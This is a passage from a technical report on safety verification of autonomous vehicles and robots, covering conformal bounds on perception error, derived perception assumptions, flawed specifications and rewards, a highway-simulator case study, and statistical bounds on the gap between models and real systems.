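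The tests covered 54 simulated scenarios, combining three tracks, three controllers and six kinds of weather. All 54 were safe with perfect perception, but with the camera only the nine in clear weather were. The other 45, in rain and fog, ended in a collision or a departure from the lane. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe and added only 2.8% to the driving time on average. In the remaining 12, the true state at some point fell outside the predicted set.

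On test data from outside the training set, the predicted set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. That is low, because the proof requires this to hold at every step. If the misses were independent, a run of 50 steps would have about a 1% chance of avoiding them all. Most misses evidently did no harm, since 33 scenarios ended safely, but the theorem doesn't explain why. Miao and colleagues also chose the five bad kinds of weather because perception failed in them, so the 73% recovery rate isn't an estimate for ordinary driving.

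Engineers can use a statistical method called *conformal prediction* to limit how often a bound on perception error will fail. If they record the worst error in each of 99 runs and sort these errors from smallest to largest, the worst error in the next run will be no larger than the 95th value with a probability of at least 95%. This holds for any distribution of errors, provided that the runs are *exchangeable*, meaning that any order of the old and new runs was equally likely. Each run should be treated as one item because errors within a run depend on one another. Bounding every reading separately in a run of 70 readings would take at least 1,399 recorded runs to reach the same 95%.

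In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) combined conformal bounds on perception error with reachable sets. Perception errors depend on the state, for example because images blur at high speed or lidar rays reflect badly from certain angles, so they computed a separate bound for each region of states. This gave much smaller reachable sets than bounds that vary only with time. One of their two test cases was an F1/10 car with lidar.

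The 2020 experiment shows how this approach can fail. If someone had calculated an error bound from runs with the shiny surfaces covered and then uncovered the surfaces, the new runs would not have been exchangeable with the old. The bound would no longer have held, and nothing in the calculation would have revealed this.

Designers can also use a bound on perception error to choose where the system goes. *VISION-SLS* (2026) computes a path and a controller together, and in one test problem the path detours through an area where perception is accurate. In an F1/10 setting, the method kept all runs safe, compared with 93% for an earlier method. The guarantee again depends on the error bound being valid.

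### Deriving what the controller needs

A perception contract needs someone to propose the permitted errors. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, showed how to compute them instead. They split the system in two, with the controller and the plant on one side and the camera and its network on the other, and analysed only the first half:

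1. Check that the controller and plant are safe if every estimate is correct. This finds errors that have nothing to do with perception.
2. Now allow any estimate in any state, however wrong, and mark every state that violates the specification.
3. Work backwards from those states to find the estimates that lead to them.
4. Remove these estimates. The sequences that remain form the *weakest assumption*.

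The assumption is the weakest that guarantees safety, because a perception system keeps the plant safe if and only if it satisfies the assumption. Any stricter requirement would rule out some safe perception systems.

The example was again a taxiing aircraft, with a 24-layer network called TaxiNet estimating its position and heading from camera images. The aircraft had to stay within 8 m of the centreline and within 35 degrees of straight ahead. In the coarsest model, the position was left, centre or right, the heading was left, straight or right, and the controller could turn left, turn right or go straight. The aircraft and controller together had 99 states, and an assumption about the estimates alone had 7. With 303 possible estimates instead of nine, the model had 92,709 states and the assumption had 301. Computing that assumption took 82 seconds on a laptop.

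The full assumption, which refers to both true and estimated states, also yields simple requirements for the network. For example, if the aircraft is on the right and heading right, three of the nine estimates are safe: right and heading right, right and heading straight, and centre and heading right. All three make the controller turn left, which is the only safe command. If the aircraft is on the right but heading straight, six of the nine estimates are safe.

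These requirements are much looser than requiring the correct answer. The error rates that Păsăreanu and colleagues list for TaxiNet imply that when the aircraft is on the right and heading right, the network's estimate is exactly correct about 31% of the time, but safe about 74% of the time and dangerous otherwise.

Păsăreanu and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove that the camera and network satisfy the assumption, because the network is too complex and nobody can model the camera and lighting precisely. Engineers can test the network against the requirements, but this gives little information about how it handles kinds of images missing from the test set. The other option is a run-time monitor that checks the estimates and stops the aircraft before it acts on one that violates the assumption. The monitor requires no assumption about unseen images, because the analysis already allows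 for arbitrarily wrong estimates.

The monitor relies heavily on the model of the plant. It receives only the estimates, not the true position. But because the model has a known starting point and exactly one outcome for each command, the sequence of estimates also determines where the modelled aircraft is. If a gust or a slippery patch moves the real aircraft somewhere else, the monitor may approve a command that is unsafe there.

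The monitor can also stop the aircraft often. Păsăreanu and colleagues estimated TaxiNet's error rates from 11,108 images and calculated the probability that the monitor would intervene. For both versions of the network they compared, this probability approached 1 as the aircraft taxied for longer, though it rose more slowly for the more accurate version.

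## What if the specification itself is wrong?

Every method described so far takes the specification as given, but errors can enter at several points between what people need and what a computer proves or trains on. Here are four of them, for a car that has to brake for an obstacle:

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| The formula doesn't mean what its author meant | "Whenever an obstacle is near, the car eventually brakes" also allows the car to brake after hitting it |
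| The requirement leaves out something people need | The car stops short of the obstacle, but on a level crossing |
| The reward is a poor substitute for the requirement | A car scores more points by driving off and crashing than by staying parked |
| The simulator implements something else | The "brake" command makes the car speed up |

### Can people tell what a formula allows?

A common argument for temporal logic is that people can read it, unlike a neural network's weights, and so can check it against their intentions. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made such claims. None had tested the claim on anyone but the paper's own authors.

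Siu and colleagues tested 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods, using a game of capture the flag on a grid. Blue robots had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding red robots, which never moved. Each participant saw 30 starting positions, each with a specification in *signal temporal logic* (STL), a temporal logic that can refer to measured quantities and time limits. Participants had to say whether every plan that met the specification would win the game, some of those plans would lose, or no plan could meet it. The specifications appeared as raw formulas, indented English text or decision trees. Participants earned money for each correct answer.

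On average, participants judged 45% of the specifications correctly, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications in the pool were valid, so answering "valid" every time would score about 50% on average. Participants tended to answer "valid". They were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed blue to lose, which are the ones a safety check is meant to catch. Siu and colleagues suspect that many participants stopped after finding one winning plan instead of considering all the plans the formula allowed.

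Participants preferred the English version, but it didn't significantly improve their scores. Familiarity with formal methods helped a little (a rank correlation of 0.28), but participants who had it were as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Formula length made no clear difference, although the longest formula had only 49 symbols.

The task was new to everyone and the group of experts was small, so the scores don't show how well a professional would check a familiar system. Siu and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier study of students and researchers who already knew temporal logic. Those participants scored higher on an easier task, deciding whether one given run satisfied a formula, but they too had more trouble recognising mismatches than matches. In the follow-up *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (2024), Hurley, Paleja and colleagues tried to improve people's performance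 with active learning, a teaching method, but the task remained hard.

### Drafts from language models

Requirements usually start as ordinary prose. The survey *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) reports that using language models to translate them into temporal logic has recently become popular. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) tested this on 15 requirements from real software documents. They had six models translate each requirement five times and checked all 450 formulas by hand. The models got between 63% and 83% right on the first try. Stronger models have appeared since, but the kinds of error are still instructive.

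One requirement permitted manual override of an automatic mode except under two special conditions. A typical wrong translation was:

always ((automatic mode and not condition 1 and not condition 2) → next, override permitted)

The formula places no restriction on the system when one of the special conditions holds, because an "if … then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. A system that always permits override therefore satisfies it. Only 5 of the 30 attempts at this requirement were correct, and four of the six models never got it right. The models also did badly on a rule that the person who starts a call may talk while everyone else may only listen, and many of their formulas covered only half of it.

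Everyday words can cause similar trouble. In an example from *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), GPT-4o translated "unless" in an aircraft navigation requirement as "not". The intended meaning was that a rule applies until certain conditions occur.

Asking two models for the same translation can expose an ambiguity. *Reachability-based Temporal Logic Verification for Reliable LLM-guided Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2026) prints two formulas for a scenario in which a vehicle must visit three places and avoid obstacles and a school. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's formula allows the visits in any order and includes a speed limit, while Llama 4's requires a fixed order and has no speed limit. A program can detect that the formulas differ, but someone who knows the task has to decide which is right. To help with such decisions, Newcomb and Ochoa had every model explain its formula in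 prose, and they found the explanations useful for difficult translations. However, Siu and colleagues found that putting formulas into English didn't make their participants noticeably better at judging them.

### Rewards that prefer a crash

Reinforcement learning replaces the formula with a *reward function*, which gives the controller points at each step. Training searches for the behaviour with the highest total. Unlike a formula, which either holds or fails, a reward function sets trade-offs, such as how many kilometres of progress make up for one collision.

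Suppose a 10 km drive earns 100 points, spread evenly over the distance, and a collision deducts 20 points and ends the drive. A car that crashes halfway scores 50 − 20 = 30, while a car that stays parked scores 0, so crashing halfway earns a higher reward than staying parked.

A penalty of 150 points puts the two outcomes in the right order, because the crash now scores −100. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, propose a second test, which measures how much risk the reward accepts. Let p be the share of drives that succeed, and find the value at which driving and staying parked are worth the same:

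100p − 100(1 − p) = 0

The break-even point is p = 0.5, or one crash for every completed drive. A completed drive and a crash together cover 10 + 5 = 15 km, so this reward favours driving as long as the car travels more than 15 km per crash. To raise that threshold to a million kilometres, the penalty would have to be 10 million points.

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten of them closely. Nine of the ten gave enough information for these calculations. Seven of the nine rewards preferred a crash halfway through the trip to staying parked. None of the nine demanded safer driving than the authors' rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American. Even the strictest would have approved of a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as that. (One of the nine was for a racing video game, where the comparison is unfair.)

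Researchers have a practical reason to keep the penalty for crashing mild. Early in training, a controller crashes constantly, so under a severe penalty it may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that the penalty can start small and rise to its true value as the driving improves, so that the final controller is trained on the reward people actually want.

They also found that at least 13 of the 19 publications used rewards that depended on how the car drove as well as on the results, for example by penalising lane changes or any distance from the centre of the lane. Such hints speed up learning, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. A reward that counts progress but leaves out comfort is also a problem, because the car gains nothing by braking gently.

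All eight research teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had tuned the reward by trial and error until the trained car behaved well. This removes the faults that show up during tuning, but nobody knows how the tuned reward will work in situations the team didn't try. Their review covers academic work up to about 2021, so it isn't evidence about the cars that companies now operate.

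### The highway case study

Even with a perfect reward, a controller is trained for the world that its simulator implements. The 2025 ABZ conference on formal methods set a shared problem of making a neural network drive safely on a simulated highway, and supplied a written specification, a simulator called highway-env and some trained networks. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) applies the theorem-proving method described earlier to this problem and reports that the simulator and the specification disagree.

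They modelled two cars in a single lane. The other car may brake or accelerate at any moment, as hard as the stated limits allow. The controlled car reacts at least once every T seconds. Its brakes always deliver a deceleration of at least b, though not always the maximum B. When it drives behind the other car, the proof requires that it starts with enough room:

x₁ + v₁²/(2b) + L < x₂ + v₂²/(2B)

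Here x₁ and v₁ are the controlled car's position and speed, x₂ and v₂ are the front car's, and L is the length of a car. The left side is where the controlled car would stop with its weakest braking, plus one car length. The right side is where the front car would stop with its strongest braking. Prebet and colleagues proved that a car whose controller maintains this gap never hits the car in front, however long the trip. From the proof they derived a check that can approve or reject each command from a neural network.

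The simulator did not match the specification, which says that the "brake" command always slows a moving car. In the simulator's supplied configuration, "brake" lowered a target speed by 5 m/s, and a second, simpler controller then adjusted the car's speed towards that target. If a car was travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s, "brake" changed the target to 15 m/s and the car accelerated. The "faster" command could also slow a car down. Prebet and colleagues discovered this by examining the supplied networks by hand. Their proof applied to the written specification, so it did not guarantee anything about these networks.

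They switched the simulator to a setting in which the network brakes, coasts or accelerates directly, and trained a new network. (This setting can also be misconfigured. It expects a minimum and a maximum acceleration, and if someone enters a list of accelerations instead, the program silently uses values between the first two.) In 1,000 runs of ordinary simulated traffic, the new network never crashed (Prebet and colleagues, slides presented in June 2025). They then tested it behind a car that braked as hard as it could, and limited the network's own car to its weakest braking, as the specification allows.

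| Front car | Controller | Crashes in 1,000 runs | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | Network alone | 0 | 17.6 |
| Ordinary traffic | Network with check | 0 | 16.7 |
| Emergency braking | Network alone | 996 | 5.4 |
| Emergency braking | Network with check | 0 | 16.5 |

All the runs started with enough room to stop, so the 996 crashes were avoidable. In the version shown in the table, a fallback controller takes over whenever the network's command fails the check. Another version uses the command the network ranks highest among those that pass. It also prevented every crash, and earned as much reward as the network alone in ordinary traffic.

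The crashes seem to have happened mainly because the network's training included hardly any cars braking hard. The simulator moves the other cars according to the Intelligent Driver Model, which researchers developed to study traffic jams and in which a car in front rarely makes an emergency stop. The simulator also always gave the network's car maximum braking power, although the specification allows for less. The test changed both conditions at once, so it can't show how much each contributed.

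The network had faults in ordinary traffic too. A verification tool searched every two-car situation the model allows and found 14,917 input regions where the network chose a command that the proof does not cover. Simulations from these regions produced 538 crashes in ordinary traffic, and braking would have prevented all of them. These faults did not show up in the 1,000 clean runs, probably because the simulator draws its starting positions from a small part of what the specification permits.

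Prebet and colleagues then trained a second network on harder scenarios. Four-fifths of the training runs began in states from which the car could avoid a crash, and at each control step another car had a 15% chance of starting an emergency stop. They also simplified the task by fixing the braking power at 5 m/s². This network drove 1,000 runs behind hard-braking cars without a crash. By the rule of thumb for crash-free runs, this supports a crash rate below about 0.3%, but only for starting positions drawn the same way.

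Verification, this time with up to four other cars on the road, took 1.9 hours and returned 11,059 unsafe regions. Simulations from these regions produced 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic and 8,713 behind braking cars, so a thousand clean runs had missed thousands of ways to crash. The two searches used different numbers of cars, so their totals don't show that the second network was worse than the first.

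A few of the crashes, 181 in ordinary traffic and 40 with braking cars, still happened when the researchers replaced the network's commands with an emergency stop, which the proof had shown to be safe. The cause was the simulator's use of Euler's method, which moves a car in small jumps, each at the speed the car had when the jump began. A car that brakes from 20 m/s at 5 m/s² needs exactly 40 m to stop, but in the simulator it needs 41 m with ten jumps per second and 40.1 m with a hundred. The error is smaller for a slower car in front, so the gap between the cars shrinks more than it should. When Prebet and colleagues used smaller jumps, these spurious crashes disappeared, while almost all of the crashes that the network had caused remained.

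The study treated its model as correct and the simulator as wrong, and its conclusion asks whether that was fair. Instead of changing the network's commands to fit the model, the study could have used a new model in which "brake" lowers a target speed. It justifies its choice by citing the written specification, and adds that many projects have no such document. The coarse time steps are clearly wrong, because real cars don't move in jumps. Which version of the commands is right depends on what the car's designers intended. The study didn't test a real car, so even perfect agreement between the document, model and simulator would not have shown that any of them matched real highway driving.

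The specification used to check the networks covers only collisions with the car in front, and it always accepts braking. A network that only braked would pass, even though it would stop on the highway with traffic behind it. Prebet and colleagues proved a separate theorem about a car approaching from behind, but they didn't verify the networks against it.

### Errors that a check can find

Some faults in a specification can be detected without knowing what people want. For example, two requirements may contradict each other, so that no system can satisfy both. *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) gives an algorithm that finds such contradictions in STL formulas with time limits.

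A proof can also succeed for the wrong reason. *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues, 2022) gives two examples in which an automated car has to stop for a stationary obstacle. No controller can stop a moving car in time if an obstacle appears directly in front of it, so the model assumes that the obstacle is always far enough away for the car to stop, and discards any run that breaks this assumption.

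The faulty controller in the first example intervenes only if one more second of full acceleration could take the car past the obstacle. If the car starts from rest 1 m away and accelerates at 1.8 m/s² for a second, it ends up 0.1 m from the obstacle, moving at 1.8 m/s. At the assumed braking rate of 3 m/s², it needs 0.54 m to stop, so in reality it would crash. But in the next cycle the model discards the run in which the obstacle stays where it is, because that run breaks the assumption. In the remaining runs the obstacle has moved away and the car never hits it, so the theorem prover accepts the proof.

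Selvaraj and colleagues fix this by adding a condition to the proof. In every state that the proof treats as safe, the model must allow the obstacle to stay where it is. The faulty controller fails this condition.

In the second example, the assumptions are so strict that the car would be safe without its safety controller. Deleting the controller and repeating the proof reveals the problem, because the proof still succeeds and so shows nothing about the controller. A more common check, that the model allows at least one successful run, would have missed it. A corrected controller passes both of the new tests. The first test depends on an engineer writing down that obstacles may stay still, which someone who never thought of that possibility wouldn't do.

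Engineers can find other errors by comparing two descriptions of the same thing, as Prebet and colleagues did with their model and the simulator. The comparison is most useful when the descriptions have separate origins. In *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write STL specifications of dangerous situations for testing driving software, such as a car cutting in. A program checks each draft for certain mistakes, such as the car under test reacting to the other car's manoeuvre before it begins, and sends faulty drafts back for repair. A draft can pass these checks and still describe the wrong situation, so Zeng and colleagues judged the finished scenarios by criteria that didn't depend on the specification. By those criteria, the method produced at least one valid scenario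 for 11 of 16 types of pre-crash situation.

### Why no check can show that a specification is complete

Here, a specification is complete if people would accept every behaviour it allows. A single unacceptable one shows that it is incomplete. Tests, proofs and careful reading can reveal such a behaviour, but it is harder to show that none exists.

Proving that a specification is complete would require a formal description of everything people find acceptable, which would be another specification open to the same doubt. Testing avoids this problem by showing people examples of what the specification allows, but they can check only a finite number and must notice what is wrong with them. A trained or synthesised controller may also behave in a way that none of the examples resembled. People can disagree about what is acceptable, too. Knox and colleagues list passengers, pedestrians, nearby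 residents, manufacturers and regulators among those with a stake in how a car drives, and know of no method for measuring how well a reward serves them all.

Some omissions don't show up in any check on the model. The braking proof at the start of this report describes the car only by its speed and its distance from the obstacle. In that model, stopping 5 m short of the obstacle is the same state whether the car is on a level crossing or on open road. No formula about speed and distance can forbid one and allow the other, so no search through the model will find the difference. Someone has to think of level crossings and add them to the model first.

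## How much can tests reveal about the gap between model and world?

A guarantee can allow for model errors up to a certain size, so engineers have to find out how large the errors are. They can't observe the plant's true equations directly, but they can run the plant for a step and subtract the state that the nominal model predicted from the state that the plant reached. The difference is the *residual*. Bounding it from a limited number of tests is difficult.

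### The largest error in 600 trials

The simplest method is to run many random trials and take the largest residual. Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) did this in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* for a four-legged robot and for a small wheeled robot in the Robotarium, a Georgia Tech laboratory that researchers can use remotely. Both robots had the same nominal model, a unicycle with a position on the floor and a heading, which obeys commands for forward speed and turning rate. The model has no legs, so the walking robot's residual includes everything its legs do.

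In each trial, a robot moved to a random point and received a random command. The researchers compared its new state with the model's prediction after a thirtieth of a second for the wheeled robot and a tenth of a second for the walking one. They then let the command continue for a second or more so that each trial would be nearly independent of the one before.

Suppose we want a bound that covers all but a fraction e of future draws. The largest residual in N trials is too small for this only if every trial missed the worst fraction e of cases. One trial misses them with probability 1 − e, so all N miss them with probability (1 − e)^N. The largest residual therefore covers a fraction 1 − e of future draws with confidence

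1 − (1 − e)^N

For the wheeled robot, N was 600 and the largest residual was 0.198. With e = 0.005, the formula gives 1 − 0.995^600 = 0.951, which agrees with the reported coverage of 99.5% at 95% confidence. The rule of thumb for clean test runs, 3/N, also gives 0.5%. The largest residual was above the 99.5th percentile of all 2,400 measurements that Akella and colleagues collected. For the walking robot, 100 trials supported 97% coverage at the same confidence.

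The single bound of 0.198 is crude because it combines metres of position with radians of heading. Most of it is probably heading error, since the wheeled robot covers less than 7 mm in a step at top speed. Separate limits for position and heading would be more precise, but they need more data. The general theorem behind the method, from a field called *scenario optimisation*, gives a lower confidence for each extra number estimated from the tests. With two limits, the same 600 trials would support 99.5% coverage with only 80% confidence.

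Akella and colleagues then added random disturbances, up to the measured bound, to the unicycle model and used it to test controllers for driving to a goal past obstacles. A controller passed if it succeeded in all of 300 simulated runs, which supports a success rate of at least 99% with 95% confidence. They tried at least ten designs for each robot, which weakens the test. If ten controllers each fail slightly more than 1% of the time, there is about a 40% chance that at least one passes. However, they also ran the final controllers in 20,000 simulated scenarios, and the results supported the 99% figure.

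On the real robots, the controllers succeeded in all 40 wheeled runs and all 10 walking runs without further tuning. Taken alone, these runs are compatible with failure rates of up to 7% for the wheeled robots and 26% for the walking ones. Arguing for lower rates depends on the model and its bound.

### From one step to a whole run

The bound applies to one step, but a run in these tests could last 200 steps. If the steps are independent and each has a 99.5% chance of staying within the bound, the chance that all 200 do is 0.995^200, or about 37%. If they aren't independent, the guaranteed probability can be zero, because the 0.5% chances of exceeding the bound can add up to 100% over 200 steps. To guarantee 99% for 200 independent steps, the researchers would have needed about 60,000 trials. The true probability may be much higher than the guaranteed one, and a robot can exceed the bound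 without hitting anything, but neither fact comes from the theorem.

The bound also depends on how Akella and colleagues chose the states and commands for their trials. They drew both at random, whereas a controller in use chooses commands based on its situation. It may turn hard whenever it is near an obstacle, where errors matter most. If hard turns make up 0.5% of the random trials and 20% of the real driving, a bound that covers 99.5% of random trials may not cover any hard turns.

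The simulated disturbances were also mild. The simulation drew each one uniformly from the permitted set, so pushes in opposite directions mostly cancelled out. Systematic errors, like those from worn brakes, add up instead. A proof that held for every sequence of permitted disturbances would cover such errors, but 300 runs with random disturbances do not.

### Bounds that depend on the state

A robot may follow its model closely on a straight line and badly in a turn. A *simulation-gap function* therefore sets a separate limit for each state and command. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2024), in *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps*, define it by the condition

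|f̂ᵢ(x, u) − fᵢ(x, u)| ≤ γᵢ(x, u)

for every state x, command u and state variable i. Here f is the nominal model, f̂ is a more accurate system and γ is the gap function. They compute γ in four steps:

1. Lay a grid over the states, so that every state is within a distance ε of a grid point.
2. At each grid point, try every command from a finite list and record the difference between f̂ and f.
3. Fit a simple function, such as a polynomial, that lies above all the recorded differences and has the lowest possible peak.
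4. Add Lε to cover the states between the grid points, where L limits how fast the difference and the fitted function can change.

The trials cover the whole grid instead of a random sample, so the result is not probabilistic, and Sangeerth and colleagues describe it as having "100% correctness guarantees". But they estimate L from finite data, and if the estimate is too low, the bound can fail between the grid points.

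In their pendulum example, L was about 7.4 for the angular velocity. With ε = 0.0056, the allowance Lε was 0.041, most of the largest total gap of 0.066. A finer grid makes this allowance smaller. When they reduced ε from 0.011 to 0.0022, the largest gap fell from 0.203 to 0.056. But a grid five times finer has 25 times as many points for a pendulum with two state variables, and 625 times as many for a system with four.

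A controller synthesised for the plain model let the pendulum leave its permitted range in the more accurate model, while one that allowed for the gap function γ kept it inside, though from a smaller set of starting states.

In all of this work, however, the "more accurate system" is itself a simulator. Sangeerth and colleagues measured how far a textbook model is from PyBullet and Gazebo, two physics simulators common in robotics. They assumed that these simulators are close to reality and did not measure how far they are from a real pendulum. Such an assumption needs checking, because the highway simulator's "brake" command could speed a car up.

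Two later papers improve the method but keep this assumption. In *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025) replaced the polynomial with a neural network, because a badly chosen formula makes the bound too loose. Data collection and training for a simple wheeled robot took about a day and a half. They left applying the method to real machines for future work.

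Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, accounted for randomness in the simulator, which the 2024 method ignored. In 1,000 Gazebo runs from the same starting point, a controller from the 2024 method hit an obstacle 44 times. For the new method, they repeated each measurement 1,000 times and bounded the difference between the model's prediction and the average outcome. The new controller had no collisions in 1,000 runs.

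The theorem behind the new controller holds with a probability of just under 96% and covers only the average path. This is a weak guarantee, because if half of the runs hit a wall on the left and the other half hit a wall on the right, the average path still goes safely down the middle. The clean runs are better evidence, but they all began at one point in one simulator. The error bound was also very loose. It allowed an error of about 0.11 in each position coordinate at every step, while the modelled robot can move only 0.01 per step. No command could make up for an error of that size at every step, so the simulator's real errors must have been far smaller.

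### Two systems that fit the same data

Random trials support a bound only if future cases come from the same distribution, and a grid supports one only if L is right. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch* that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable.

They consider a robot that is about to carry out a fixed sequence of commands, such as the short bursts of movement that many learned controllers produce. The engineers have a nominal model and a finite number of one-step measurements from the real system. A *certifier* is a program that takes all this and either declines or returns a *tube*, which is a set of possible states for each step of the plan. If the tube avoids every obstacle, the plan gets a certificate. Ideally, a certifier would have three properties:

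- It is sound, so the tube contains the true path for every system that fits the data.
- It is informative, so the tube has a finite width.
- It is free of assumptions beyond the data, so the residual may take any value where nobody has measured it.

No deterministic certifier can have all three once the plan enters a region without data. To see why, suppose engineers have measured a car only below 20 m/s, and the plan reaches 25 m/s. We can build two systems from any smooth residual that fits the measurements. System A adds to it a smooth bump of height a, which is zero outside a small region around the plan's state at 25 m/s. System B subtracts the same bump from it.

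Both systems agree with every measurement, so the certifier receives the same input for both and returns the same tube. The two cars follow the same path until they reach the bump, and one step later they are 2a apart. A tube that contains both must be at least 2a wide, and since nothing limits a, no finite width is enough. More data at low speeds would not change this, and a new measurement near 25 m/s would help only a little, because a narrower bump still fits beside it.

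An engineer could reasonably rule out a car whose brakes go from normal to useless between 24.9 and 25.1 m/s, but that judgement comes from knowledge of brakes, not from the measurements. Adding this assumption gives up the third property and still leaves some uncertainty. Huang and colleagues also proved that if the residual and its rates of change have known limits, the bump's height is limited, but every sound tube must still have a minimum width. This minimum depends on how much the later steps of the plan magnify the bump's effect, just as the growth of modelling errors depends on whether there is feedback.

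The result doesn't contradict the bound from random trials. That bound allows a fraction of trials to fail and covers only new trials drawn from the same distribution as the old ones. These two limits make the guarantee weak enough that the theorem doesn't rule it out.

### What a Lipschitz bound adds

One assumption that restores the certificate is a Lipschitz bound on the residual, which limits how much it can change as the state and the command change. Suppose a car's residual is 0.02 m at 10 m/s and 0.05 m at 20 m/s, with no measurement noise, and can change by at most 0.01 m for each m/s of speed. At 15 m/s, the first measurement allows values from −0.03 to 0.07 m and the second allows 0 to 0.10 m, so the residual must be between 0 and 0.07 m. At 30 m/s, the range is −0.05 to 0.15 m, almost three times as wide, because the nearest measurement is further away.

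Data can refute such a bound. The two measurements differ by 0.03 m over 10 m/s, so the residual must change by at least 0.003 m per m/s somewhere between them, which rules out a limit of 0.002. But the data can't show that 0.01 is right, because the residual might jump at 16 m/s and return to normal at 17 m/s without affecting either measurement. A valid bound has to come from elsewhere, for example from equations of motion in which the mass and the friction lie within known ranges. Sangeerth and Jagtap, among others, estimated L from the slopes between measured points, but this gives only a candidate value that further data may refute.

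Huang and colleagues built a certifier called ForeReach on this basis. It takes the declared bound as an input and first checks whether any pair of measurements contradicts it. It then computes the possible residuals at each step of the plan and adds them to the nominal model's prediction to form the tube. It does not certify the plan if the data contradict the bound, if the tube leaves the region for which the engineer declared the bound, or if the tube comes too close to an obstacle.

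The tests of ForeReach used two simulated systems, a moving point and a car with six state variables. Some plans stayed in a corridor that the data covered, and others left it. The tests also compared ForeReach with several other methods, including *global calibration*, which fits one residual bound to all the data and applies it everywhere.

For the moving point, global calibration certified every plan that left the corridor. None of its tubes contained the true path, and half of the certified plans were unsafe. ForeReach certified none of these plans but certified 99.8% of the safe plans inside the corridor.

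For the car, ForeReach certified 49% of the safe plans in the corridor with 25 measurements and 98% with 400. Outside the corridor, the same increase in measurements reduced the share of true paths that global calibration's tubes contained from 42% to 4.5%. All the new measurements came from inside the corridor, so they made the tubes narrower without giving any information about the places where the other plans went.

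The location of the data also mattered for learned controllers. Huang and colleagues sorted a trained policy's plans by their distance from the nearest data. ForeReach did not certify 5% of the plans in the closest quarter and 96% of those in the furthest quarter. With 400 measurements along the policy's usual routes, it certified 97% of the safe plans, compared with 70% when the same number of measurements lay elsewhere.

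They also deliberately gave ForeReach a false bound. The residual changed almost 32 times as fast as declared, but no pair of measurements revealed this. ForeReach issued a certificate, and the simulated system reached the obstacle. Even when they halved the declared bound, which made it even less accurate, the check found a contradiction in only 9 of 140 test conditions. In one variant with measurement noise, ForeReach declined to issue a certificate, but only because the noise had made the tube wide enough to touch the obstacle.

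### Conformal prediction for whole runs

Conformal prediction, used in the section on sensors to bound perception errors, avoids the problem of adding up steps by treating each run as a single item. It needs neither a Lipschitz bound nor a model of the plant. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2023) applies it to predicting whether a run already under way will end safely.

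An aircraft must stay above a minimum altitude, and a neural network uses the flight so far to forecast the smallest margin above that altitude over the next few seconds. To test the forecasts, engineers run the network on 19 recorded flights and note how much it overestimates the margin on each. Suppose the 18th smallest of these errors is 30 m. If the next flight resembles the recorded ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking, so it is at most 30 m with a probability of at least 18/20, or 90%. The engineers can then predict safety at that level if the forecast margin is 50 m, but not if it is 20 m.

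In general, with K recorded runs and a permitted failure probability δ, the bound is the error with rank

p = (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up

If p is greater than K, no finite bound exists. A 95% bound therefore needs at least 19 runs.

Lindemann and colleagues tested the method on a simulated F-16 fighter with 5,680 recorded flights. Their 95% bound held in 96 of 100 new flights, and no flight that the method predicted to be safe broke the altitude limit. They also tested two simulated cars on a long bend, with 200 recorded runs each. For each car, the bound held in 95 of 100 runs. One car left its permitted part of the road in a run that the method had predicted to be safe, but the method allows for some failures.

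The 95% is an average over random variation in both the new run and the recorded runs. An engineer has only one set of recordings, which may be unrepresentative. With 99 recorded runs, the 95th smallest error covers 95% of future runs on average, but there is a one in 20 chance that it covers less than 91%. Using the 98th smallest error instead gives at least 95% confidence of covering at least 95% of future runs.

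Akella and colleagues gave this kind of guarantee, and the scenario method and conformal prediction are closely related. *Zono-Conformal Prediction* (2025) points out that a conformal bound is the solution of a scenario problem with one adjustable number. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) compares the two methods for computing reachable sets from data. For a stated coverage with a stated confidence, it recommends the scenario method with a few of the largest errors discarded, because this needs fewer samples than conformal prediction for an equivalent result.

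### The price of a change in conditions

The ranking argument needs exchangeable runs, a condition that may no longer hold after a move from the simulator to the real machine. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to cover a limited change. The engineer declares how far apart the old and new distributions can be, and the method compensates by taking a larger error from the list.

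The calculation is simple if the engineer measures the change by total variation distance, the measure used earlier for models that give probabilities. Call the declared distance s. An error bound that covers 98% of the old runs must cover at least 98% − s of the new ones, so the engineer has to aim higher by s. The formula of Zhao and colleagues then reduces to

p = (K + 1)(1 − δ + s), rounded up

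With 99 recorded runs and a target of 95%, the results are:

| Declared shift s | Error to use as the bound |
|---|---|
| 0 | 95th smallest |
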